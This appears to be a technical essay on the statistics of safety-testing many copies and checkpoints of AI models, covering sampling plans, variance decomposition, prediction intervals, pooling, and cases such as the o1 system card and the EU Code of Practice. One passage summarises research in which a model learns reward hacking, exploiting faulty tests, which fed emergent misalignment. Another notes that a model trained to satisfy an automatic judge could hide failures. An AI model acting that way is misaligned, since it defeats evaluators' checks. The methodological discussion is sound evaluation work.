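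Kaur uses the same arithmetic to show that 299 prompts without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on a failure rate, and traces this kind of limit to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Here, though, the evaluator has to count units instead of prompts, because a thousand more prompts for the same unit would not lower the 5% limit.

Nuclear engineers also use a rule based on 59 samples, which *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes. They run a computer simulation 59 times and can then be 95% confident that the highest result is above the 95th percentile of all possible results. Similarly, the worst failure rate among 59 random units very probably exceeds the rates of at least 95% of the fleet. But the rule can greatly overestimate the 95th percentile. In one of Hallee and Metzroth's tests, it gave 2.31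 when the true value was 1.645.

Small fleets need fewer tests, because each unit tested leaves fewer places for a defect to hide. If five units in a fleet of 100 are defective, the chance that a random sample of 45 misses all of them is

(55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 4.6%,

so 45 units are enough for 95% confidence of finding at least one. With 44, the chance of missing all five is 5.1%.

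This limit applies to the whole fleet, including the tested units. If five defective units escaped the sample, all five would be among the 55 untested units, so 9% of those would be defective. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that ISO 2859-2, an international standard for sampling inspection, also limits the risk only for the whole lot, even though testing sometimes destroys the items. Testing a model does not destroy it, but a provider may have shut down the tested copies by the time someone relies on the result.

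Tests also miss defects. If a test catches a defective unit only half the time, and 5% of a large fleet is defective, each randomly chosen unit has a 2.5% chance of failing. The evaluator then needs to test 119 units to bring the chance of seeing no failures down to 4.9% (0.975¹¹⁹). In the fleet of 100 with five defective units, the evaluator needs to test 90. The small-fleet calculation uses a formula that *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies to shipments of salamanders.

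A weak test on many units can take fewer requests than a strong test on a few. Suppose a defective copy misbehaves on 1% of prompts and a healthy copy never does. A test with 69 prompts catches a defective copy half the time, so it needs 119 copies and about 8,200 requests. A test with 299 prompts catches it 95% of the time, so it needs only 62 copies but about 18,500 requests. Both figures assume that each prompt has an independent chance of revealing the defect. If the defect appears only in Korean, English prompts will miss it in every copy.

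No sample can prove that a fleet has no defective units. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that certainty about a population of animals would require a perfect test of every individual.

### Acceptance sampling in manufacturing

Dodge and Romig popularised acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects some of the items in a lot to decide whether to accept it. The US military used it for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship and shipping them untested could have led to failures in battle. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality.

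A sampling plan sets the number of items to inspect, n, and the largest number of defective items that still lets the lot pass, c. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, explains that a plan has to balance the risk that the buyer accepts a bad lot against the risk that the buyer rejects a good one. The rule of 59 clean units addresses only the first risk. A large fleet with a 1% defect rate that the provider considers acceptable will still fail this test 45% of the time.

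Testing more units and allowing a few defects reduces the risk of rejecting a good fleet. In one of the chapter's examples, inspectors test 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accept the lot if at most three are defective. A lot with 1% defective items passes 97% of the time, and one with 5% passes 8% of the time.

Inspectors can often reach a decision sooner by sampling in two stages. They first test 88 items, accepting the lot if at most one is defective and rejecting it if at least four are. If two or three are defective, they test another 88 and accept the lot if at most four of the 176 are defective. This plan accepts bad lots about as rarely as the single-stage plan, but takes only about 106 tests on average when 1% of items are defective.

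Plans like these could work well for copies of a model. Allowing some failures makes sense when healthy units occasionally fail the test by chance. When a batch fails, some manufacturers inspect every remaining item and replace the defective ones, and an AI provider could do this easily by reinstalling its copies from verified files. But allowing three defective units would be hard to defend if each one gives out instructions for making weapons. In that case, the evaluator should investigate the cause of any confirmed failure before accepting the fleet.

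### When faults share a cause

*Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a definition of a lot as material accumulated "under conditions that are considered uniform for sampling purposes". AI fleets often don't meet this definition, because one configuration error can affect hundreds of copies in the same place.

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 copies in 20 data centres of equal size, and every copy in one centre is misconfigured. A random sample of 59 copies has at least a 95% chance of including a faulty one, even though the faulty copies share a cause, because the evaluator chose each copy at random from the whole fleet. If the evaluator instead tests 20 copies in each of three randomly chosen centres, 60 in total, the chance is only 15%. Testing one copy in every centre would find the fault with only 20 copies, provided the test always detects it. When evaluators can guess what might cause a fault,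 stratifying the sample by that cause is therefore better than enlarging it.

A fault in the weights affects every copy that uses them, so testing 59 copies gives no more information about that fault than running all the prompts on one. It also gives no upper limit on how many future models from the same training recipe would be defective. To get that limit, the evaluator would need 59 separately trained models, which is far too expensive for large models.

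Faults can also reach the whole fleet after the test. A provider can update all its copies overnight, whereas an inspected lot of bullets stays the same. The previous day's sample then gives no protection against faults the update introduced. NIST describes sampling plans as one-off checks, in contrast to long-run quality control. A provider should treat each new version or configuration as a new lot and keep testing small random samples between updates.

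### Meta's representative model set

Meta makes decisions about its large fleet of models that rank and select advertisements by testing a small, deliberately chosen sample. Testing every new technique on every model had become too expensive, according to *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026). The team grouped the models by their stage in the ranking process, size, hardware, the user action they predict, the product they serve, and restrictions on their data, then took one model from each group.

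The team compared several ways to group the models and choose representatives. They applied 15 techniques to the representative models and to a separate test set of models, and measured each technique's average improvement in each set. They chose the grouping for which the two sets of averages correlated best, at 0.805.

A correlation of 0.805 means that results on the representative models account for about 65% of the variation in results on the test set. With only 15 techniques, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.50 to 0.93. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, because the team picked the grouping that gave the highest value. The team also checks promising techniques on models outside the representative set.

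The team also rejects a technique if more than 10% of the representative models get worse by at least 0.05%, even if the average improves. Liu and colleagues argue that a technique that typically gains 5% but harms 20% of models is riskier for a fleet than one that gains 2% and harms 2% of them.

When Liu and colleagues moved models to a standard design built from techniques that had passed tests on the representative set, about 4.4% of the models performed poorly and had trouble training. The team suspects unusual data or very specialised goals but has not found a definite cause. One model per group can represent the group's average, but the team would need to test at least two per group, chosen at random, to estimate how much models within a group differ.

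Developers could adapt the approach to language models by grouping copies according to precision, serving software, tools and system prompt. But Meta's figures measure how well improvements in ad predictions carry over between models, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with refusal rates before using a representative set for safety claims.

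## Estimating how untested units will behave

The most common mistake in analyzing results is to treat thousands of answers from a few models as if each came from a different model. Suppose an evaluator tests three models from separate runs of one training recipe on 1,000 prompts each, and they fail on 8%, 10% and 12%. If the evaluator treats these as 3,000 independent answers, the average failure rate is 10% with a 95% margin of error of 1.1 points. That margin is about right for these three models, but it should be 5.0 points for the recipe because the evaluator has tested only three models from it.

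### The run as the unit of analysis

Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in a single run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. Researchers can avoid the mistake by finding the level at which conditions are set afresh for each unit, summarising each unit at that level with one number, and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

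The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all the answers to a prompt and its paraphrases into one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. That grouping suits a claim about how the tested models behave on other prompts, but a claim about the next training run requires treating each run as a unit.

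Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, analysed their results both ways. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Learning to do this can cause emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. To try to prevent that, they first trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They then taught it to hack through reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests. The documents seem to have increased misalignment, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs that started from the document-trained model, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

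Jose and Stastny calculate the error bars in their main chart from evaluation scores pooled across runs, so the bars can understate how much runs differ. Four runs of 101 test scenarios each supply 404 scores. In an appendix, they therefore reduce each run to a single score and apply an exact permutation test. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual split, with the four highest scores in one group, gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

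The p-value of 0.008 is the smallest that nine runs could have given. It shows only that the two groups' scores do not overlap, not how far apart they are. With three runs in each group, there are 20 possible splits and the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so a test at the 5% level could never detect a difference of any size. The four document-trained runs also appear to share one starting model, so the test covers repeats of the reinforcement learning but not of the document training.

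A single training run is still enough to estimate some effects within that run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes studies of memorisation that compare documents included in the training data with documents left out. The documents are the units, so a study with many of them can estimate the average effect for that run precisely. But all the documents act on the same weights, so training on one can change how the model handles another. Such a study also can't measure how much the effect would vary between runs.

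### Splitting a score into its sources

Reducing each unit to one number discards its response profile. To keep that information, an evaluator can give k units the same m prompts, collect n answers to each, and write every score as

score = mean + unit + prompt + unit×prompt + noise.

The mean is the overall average, and each of the other terms is a deviation with its own variance. Standard formulas estimate these variances from four quantities:

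- Vᵤ is the variance of the units' averages.
- V_q is the variance of the prompts' averages.
- Vₑ is the average variance among repeated answers by one unit to one prompt.
- V_c is the variance left in the units' rates on each prompt after subtracting the unit's average and the prompt's average and adding back the mean. The sum of squares is divided by (k − 1)(m − 1).

| Term | What it means | Estimate of its variance |
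|---|---|---|
| Unit | How far this unit's average is from the mean | Vᵤ − V_c/m |
| Prompt | How far this prompt's average, over all units, is from the mean | V_q − V_c/k |
| Unit×prompt | How far this unit's rate on this prompt is from what the other terms predict | V_c − Vₑ/n |
| Noise | How one answer differs from the unit's usual rate on that prompt | Vₑ |

The unit×prompt term captures differences in the shape of units' response profiles. Suppose unit A fails on one prompt 90% of the time and on another 10% of the time, while unit B does the reverse. Both units and both prompts average 50%, so the unit and prompt terms are zero and the unit×prompt term accounts for all the variation in failure rates. If that term were always zero, units' profiles would differ only in overall level.

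The term is also directly related to the correlation between profiles. If σ_q² is the prompt variance and σ_uq² the unit×prompt variance, two units' true profiles have an expected correlation of about

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_uq²).

Chang and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.81 between separate runs, which implies that about 19% of the variation in a model's rates from prompt to prompt was specific to its run.

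Estimating σ_uq² takes at least two units and at least two answers per prompt. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has seven models score the same texts but uses only one score per model and text, so its residual variance mixes random noise with real differences in how each model reads a particular text. With only one unit, the question noise that Wang separates from answer noise combines σ_q² and σ_uq², so the evaluator can't tell which hard prompts would also be hard for the unit's siblings.

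If an analysis leaves out a source of variance, that variance is counted as part of another source. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) relates this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology. A researcher who collects one answer per prompt may mistake random differences between answers for effects of the prompt's wording.

Software for mixed models, which estimate several variances at once, can handle gaps in the data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a mixed model to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 AI models, nine benchmarks and 13 scaffolds (programs that run a model as an agent). It includes a model×benchmark term because differences in how models perform across benchmarks can change a ranking even when the models' average effects stay the same. As in generalizability theory, the evaluator has to treat units as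 random if the claim covers untested siblings. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose their judging models deliberately and don't want to generalise to others.

### Subtracting sampling noise from the spread

Units' measured rates differ more than their true rates because each measurement includes chance error. If s² is the variance of the measured rates, the variance of the true rates is roughly

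σᵤ² ≈ s² − average squared standard error.

The rates 8%, 10% and 12% have a sample standard deviation of 2 points, so their variance is 4. With 1,000 separate prompts per model, the squared standard errors average 0.90. Subtracting this from the variance leaves 3.10, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is √3.10, or about 1.8 points.

With 200 prompts per model, the squared standard errors average 4.49 and the estimate becomes −0.49. A variance can't be negative, so analysts report zero. But a zero estimate shows only that chance could explain the whole spread, and the three models may still differ by several points.

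If all three models answered the same 200 prompts, an evaluator who uses the usual standard errors will subtract too much, because those errors include the prompts' shared difficulty, which adds nothing to the spread among the models' scores. If half of the error variance comes from this shared difficulty, the evaluator should subtract only 2.24, which leaves a variance of 1.76, or a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The table's formula for the unit variance already includes this correction, because V_c excludes the prompts' shared effects.

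Three units also give a very rough estimate of the spread. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2 points measured from three units has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 12.6 points. With ten units, the interval is 1.4 to 3.7 points.

### The average and the next unit

A confidence interval for the average and a prediction interval for the next unit answer different questions. With k tested units, an average rate x̄ and a standard deviation s between the measured rates, the two intervals are

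average: x̄ ± t × s / √k

next unit: x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k).

The multiplier t accounts for s being an estimate. At the 95% level, t is 4.30 for three units and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of units grows. Under the second square root, the 1 represents the next unit's variation around the average, and 1/k represents the uncertainty about the average.

If three tested units have failure rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, the interval for the average is 10 ± 5.0 percentage points, and the interval for the next unit is 10 ± 9.9. The next model from this recipe could plausibly fail on almost none of the prompts or on a fifth of them. With ten units of the same average and spread, the intervals narrow to ± 1.4 and ± 4.7. Testing more units would shrink the interval for the average towards zero, but the interval for the next unit would stay above about ± 3.9 because the units themselves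 differ.

Evaluators who report only the interval for the average can therefore give a false impression of safety. After testing ten units, they could correctly report that the recipe's average failure rate is very likely below 12%, even though the next model might well fail on 14% of prompts.

The prediction interval applies to one further unit, tested in the same way. Of 100 further units, about five would fall outside a correctly calibrated 95% interval. The formula assumes that the rates are roughly normally distributed. That assumption does not hold if most copies in a fleet fail on 1% of prompts and a few misconfigured copies fail on 50%. A small sample of only correctly configured copies would then give an interval that is much too narrow.

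### The chance that the next unit is the worst

Exchangeability alone gives a simpler result that holds for any distribution. If k tested units and one untested unit are exchangeable, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. Ignoring ties, the untested unit is therefore worse than the worst tested unit with probability

1 / (k + 1).

After three tests, the chance that the next unit is worse than every tested unit is 25%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 tests. If ties are possible, for example because most copies never fail, the chance that the next unit is strictly worse after k tests is at most 1/(k + 1).

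This probability is an average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. The rule of 59 clean units under "Choosing which units to test, and how many" is more demanding because it gives 95% confidence about the particular sample the evaluator drew. After 59 tests, the next unit has a 1/60 chance, or 1.7%, of being worse than all of them.

The same reasoning gives less assurance about a whole fleet. If k units are tested at random and n remain untested, the worst unit is untested with probability n/(n + k). An evaluator who tests ten random copies from a fleet of 1,000 therefore has a 99% chance of missing the worst one. This probability doesn't measure how much worse that copy might be than the worst tested copy, and limiting that gap takes either many more tests or an assumption about the distribution.

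### Partial pooling

Evaluators often have a lot of data on some units and very little on others. They could give every unit the group's average, which is called complete pooling, or use only each unit's own results, which is no pooling. Partial pooling is, as *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) puts it, an intermediate between the two. In the simplest version, the estimate for a unit is

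w × its own rate + (1 − w) × the group's average,

where

w = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + SE²)

and SE is the standard error of the unit's own rate. Units with little data get a small w, so their estimates move most of the way to the group's average.

Suppose the group's average failure rate is 10% and the units' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. One copy fails on 16 of 100 prompts. Its standard error, calculated at the group's rate, is 3 points, so the weight w on its own result is 4/13 and the pooled estimate is 11.8%. Another copy fails on 400 of 2,500 prompts, which is also 16%. Its standard error is only 0.6 points, so its pooled estimate is 15.5%. An untested copy has no results of its own, so its estimate is the group's average of 10%, with an uncertainty of at least 2 points.

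*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates a comparison of two models on three tasks with pass-or-fail results. One task has only about 100 questions, while the others have thousands. Prior information about performance reduces the noise from the small task.

Pooling can also change a test's conclusion. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested whether ending an evaluation early changed its results, using nine combinations of conditions. When analysed separately, six of the nine passed an equivalence test and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine passed. The three extra passes are justified if the nine effects are similar, but pooling can also hide a unit that is different. The copy that failed on 16 of 100 prompts might be misconfigured, and a pooled estimate of 11.8% would make it look nearly normal.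 Testing that copy further is better than relying on the pooled figure.

The weight w depends on σᵤ, which is hard to estimate from only two or three units. Bayesian methods add a prior, which describes the values of σᵤ that seemed plausible before testing. The table shows how two priors affect the 95% prediction interval for the next unit. Each row assumes an average of 10% and a measured standard deviation of 2 points. One prior is equivalent to having observed a standard deviation of 1 point among five earlier units, and the other to having observed 5 points.

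| Units tested | No prior information | Prior spread of 1 point | Prior spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 9.9 | ± 4.0 | ± 12.0 |
| 10 | ± 4.7 | ± 4.0 | ± 7.3 |
| 30 | ± 4.2 | ± 3.9 | ± 5.3 |

Changing the prior triples the width of the interval when there are three units, but changes it by only about a third when there are 30. Two units are of little use without a prior, since rates of 9% and 11% give an interval of 10% ± 22 percentage points, which includes impossible negative rates.

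An evaluator with few units should state the prior, explain where it came from and show the result under at least one less favourable prior. Repeated runs of a similar model are a good source for the prior. A prior that treats the units as nearly identical would assume most of what the evaluator is trying to show.

### Predicting scores from other models' results

An evaluator may also have a few results for a new model and many for other models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, and their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

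It first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts each score as

overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + correction,

and converts the result back. The first three parts correspond to the mean, unit and prompt terms of the variance model. The correction is the predictable part of the interaction. The method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two numbers, multiplies them in pairs and adds the products. Two numbers per model predicted hidden scores better than one or three did. When the researchers looked for the main patterns in the completed scores, the first followed general ability, and the second separated areas such as coding and competition mathematics.

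When the researchers hid some of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, or 7.8% of the true score. The typical error for each model had a median of 7.6% across models. Using each benchmark's average score as the prediction gave a median error of about 10 points. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

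A median is a poor guide to the worst errors, and the method's 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide. If the predicted score is 70, the true score could easily be 60 or 80. Such a prediction may be good enough for deciding which benchmark to run next, but it is far too imprecise to show that a new checkpoint is within two points of the old one.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier. With one known score for the new model, the median error was 9.20 points, falling to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores, so revealing ten set nearly half of its errors to zero.

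Predictions were worse for models without a close peer, meaning another model with a very similar pattern of scores. Removing close peers from the data increased prediction errors, but removing other models from the same developer made no clear difference.

The study provides almost no evidence about safety. Only one of the 133 benchmarks is labelled a safety test, and it was the hardest to predict from any other single benchmark. Its strongest correlation was 0.62, with a programming test, while the median benchmark correlated at 0.97 with its closest match. Some of those high correlations rest on as few as five models, so they may be inflated. But the safety test's weak correlation fits Kadadekar's finding that compression can sharply reduce refusals while general quality holds, a change that a prediction based on ability scores would miss.

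### Learning from the errors on earlier models

Another approach combines an easy-to-obtain measurement of the new model with both easy-to-obtain and hard-to-obtain measurements of earlier ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this works. For each earlier model, the evaluator calculates the gap between the two results. If the new model is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its unknown gap is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The 1/(k + 1) rule follows from the same fact.

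Suppose a developer has tested 19 earlier models with both an automatic judge and human reviewers, and the gap between the two (the human failure rate minus the judge's) ranged from −3 to +1 percentage points. The new model's gap has a 1/20 chance of being lower than all 19 and a 1/20 chance of being higher. If the judge puts the new model's failure rate at 6%, the 90% interval for the human result is therefore 3% to 7%. The interval need not be centred on the judge's figure, so it corrects for a judge that is usually too strict. With fewer than 19 earlier models, the method can't give a finite two-sided 90% interval.

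Tan and Zrnic tested the method on 73 models from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. They used an automatic rater's predictions of users' votes to estimate each model's win rate in the human votes. Intervals computed by treating the automatic votes as human votes contained the true win rate for only 19% of models. The corrected intervals, with a target of 90%, contained it for 91.8% and had a median width of 3.2 points. A more cautious version, which accounts for sampling error in the human votes, produced intervals that contained the true win rate for all 73 models but were about twice as wide.

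They also applied the method to opinion surveys in which a language model imitated the respondents. When they used the errors from a 2016 survey to correct estimates for 2020, the intervals contained 97% of 33 average ratings, compared with 3% without the correction. But the median interval was almost 30 points wide on a 100-point scale, so the method can account for a poor measurement's errors without making the measurement precise.

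The guarantee of 90% coverage holds on average over models drawn from the same population as the earlier ones, but not necessarily for a particular model or an unusual type of model. Tan and Zrnic show that coverage can fall when exchangeability fails. The size of the drop depends on how much swapping the new model with an earlier one would change the expected pattern of gaps, which the evaluator rarely knows. The Arena test left out one model at a time, so it used later models to help predict earlier ones, which is easier than predicting the next release.

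The same weakness matters for safety tests, on which Tan and Zrnic have not tried the method. A developer might train a new model to satisfy the automatic judge, which could make the judge miss more failures than before. The gap might also grow steadily from one checkpoint to the next, so that the newest would usually have the largest gap. Plotting the earlier gaps by date would reveal a steady trend, but not a sudden change in the newest model. To guard against a sudden change, the evaluator can have people review a small sample of the new model's answers. Tan and Zrnic show how to combine such a sample with the correction by calculating a 95% interval from each and keeping only the overlap, which gives at least 90% coverage if both intervals are valid. If the two intervals don't overlap, the earlier models are probably a poor guide to the new one.

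## When developers and regulators accept an earlier model's results

Thorough safety tests take weeks, and a model often changes until days before its release. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests at least 20 working days for most tests of severe risks. To avoid delaying a release, a developer therefore has to decide whether results from an earlier checkpoint still apply. The same chapter also has a rule for applying one model's results to a different model.

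### Tests of an unfinished o1

In December 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a system card (a report on a model's safety tests). The analyst Dylan Patel noticed that o1 did worse on many of the card's tests than o1-preview, the trial version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had run the tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. When asked why OpenAI did not redo them, Roon said progress was so fast that the company had to write cards more often. Roon added that the tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do.

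Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), found it unacceptable that the card reported a weaker model's results under o1's name, since it was supposed to establish whether o1 had dangerous capabilities. OpenAI describes the card's capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training could bring out more capability. Mowshowitz points out that someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound.

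Roon's defence could still hold if o1 was so far below the danger thresholds that a somewhat better checkpoint could not have crossed them. Mowshowitz thought a proper retest might move some of o1's risk ratings from low to medium, but would have been surprised by a rating of high. However, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much better the released model was, and weak instruction-following can hide a lot of ability. After running its own tests, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used the tools incorrectly. If a checkpoint passes 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious, a later checkpoint that fixes half of those spurious failures would score 61%.

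Later checkpoints are usually more capable, so applying an earlier checkpoint's capability result to a later one tends to underestimate the risk. If OpenAI had rerun even a fraction of the tests on the released weights, it would have had an estimate of the gap between the tested and released versions, and a basis for deciding whether the other results still held.

### The scores that changed at the GPT-6 Astra launch

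OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed several published scores within hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived versions of the announcement. The table lists some of the changes, including changes to scores for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

| Score | First version | Later on September 3 | Evening of September 4 |
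|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also thought such changes were normal, because these factors are all typically still changing in the last days before a launch.

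Not every change was noise, though. Sol's 11.5% was a correct score, but it came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell for that model. The software around the model mattered even more. The creators of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, measured 99.9% for Astra with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with their standard set.

The system card doesn't give enough information to tell whether the hallucination figures differed by chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that it omits even the number of test items. With 500 items and independent answers, the gap between 4.2% and 2% would be about two standard errors, which could just about be chance. With 5,000 items it would be more than six, so something about the model or the test must have changed.

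According to a note on the announcement, the scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Reporting the maximum is sensible when the claim is about how dangerous a model could be, but it is a poor way to show how often a customer's copy will make things up. Chen wants companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test, which would at least let readers tell these cases apart.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and the argument from scaffolding

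A product can also change a great deal while the weights stay the same. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive option for difficult tasks, but the system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author reported that they could find no public safety tests of Pro. They argued that it was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks.

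They had found the problem by accident. While testing an earlier generation on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, they ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The mistake cost $6,000, and the scores were noticeably higher than they expected. When they looked for published results for comparison, they found GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either.

A commenter replied that the Pro models appear to use the same weights as the ordinary ones, with scaffolding that collects several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The commenter argued that OpenAI had already checked that the underlying model was safe to release even if someone built malicious scaffolding around it, so OpenAI's own scaffolding needed no separate check. Mahajan and the co-author then amended their post to accept that Pro was probably the ordinary model with scaffolding and that others had raised the same complaint about o3-pro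 and GPT-5, but they still wanted someone to test the whole system.

How much scaffolding of this kind can add depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the software makes n independent attempts and always recognises a success, the system succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model completes a task 10% of the time, the system completes it 57% of the time with eight attempts. Extra attempts don't help with a task the model can never do. The same formula applies to refusals. If a model helps with a certain harmful request in 5% of its answers, eight attempts could raise that rate to 34% when the software prefers helpful answers to refusals, and would lower it when the software prefers refusals.

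The commenter's argument therefore holds only if the tests of the underlying model used scaffolding at least as strong as Pro's. OpenAI's own documents suggest that the company can't assume this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound, partly because scaffolding keeps improving. OpenAI also did test the Pro version of GPT-5 on biological tasks, according to a passage that Mahajan's side quotes from the system card, because the extra computation can raise scores and the model was already close to a risk threshold.

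That policy looks right, because the further a model is from a threshold, the safer it is to skip testing its scaffolded version. Mahajan and the co-author themselves thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also cover it. Their original headline was too strong, but readers of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card could not check how far Pro was from the threshold.

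### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out when a developer may rely on another model's assessment. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it came out on July 10, 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

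Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. The risks always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model might therefore qualify as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

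A safe reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with the report received by the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. Second, the developer must know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other companies' models if the developer has the weights and everything else a full assessment would need. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

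The exception for older models is the weak point, because it allows a model released in June 2025 to be a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard, as long as no one has reason to think it unsafe.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
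- **Benchmarks.** On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- **Known differences.** No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

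The developer must add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information in the benchmarks, the known differences, and its own knowledge of the reference model.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that it was dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it had skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during those months even though the comparison no longer holds, unless the new evidence also makes the newer model's own risks unacceptable.

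### How small is a negligible margin?

Read literally, the benchmark condition would fail most models that are exactly as capable as their reference. If two models have the same true scores, the new one will be ahead by chance on about half of the benchmarks. The probability that it scores at or below the reference on all of five independent benchmarks is 1/32, or 3%. Allowing a lead of up to one standard error of the difference on each benchmark raises that probability to 42%, and allowing two raises it to 89%.

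But two standard errors can be large. On a benchmark with 200 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of 5 points if their answers are independent, so the allowance would be 10 points. Reducing the allowance to 1 point would take 20,000 questions, too many for a light-weight benchmark. Giving both models the same questions helps, but on a short test a real increase could still fall within the allowance. The safety margin has the opposite effect, because the developer has to assume that the new model may be worse than it looks.

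The Code does not specify a number for either margin. A developer could make the condition precise by choosing an equivalence margin before the test and requiring the upper confidence limit on the increase in risk to fall below it. A one-sided test is enough because only an increase matters here.

### A smaller sibling and a compressed release

Suppose a developer has assessed the largest model in a family and wants to release a smaller one that is still advanced enough for the Code to apply. The smaller model will usually score lower on tests of biology and hacking. For risks that depend mainly on knowledge and skill, that is good evidence that the smaller model poses no greater risk, and requiring a second full round of outside testing would add little.

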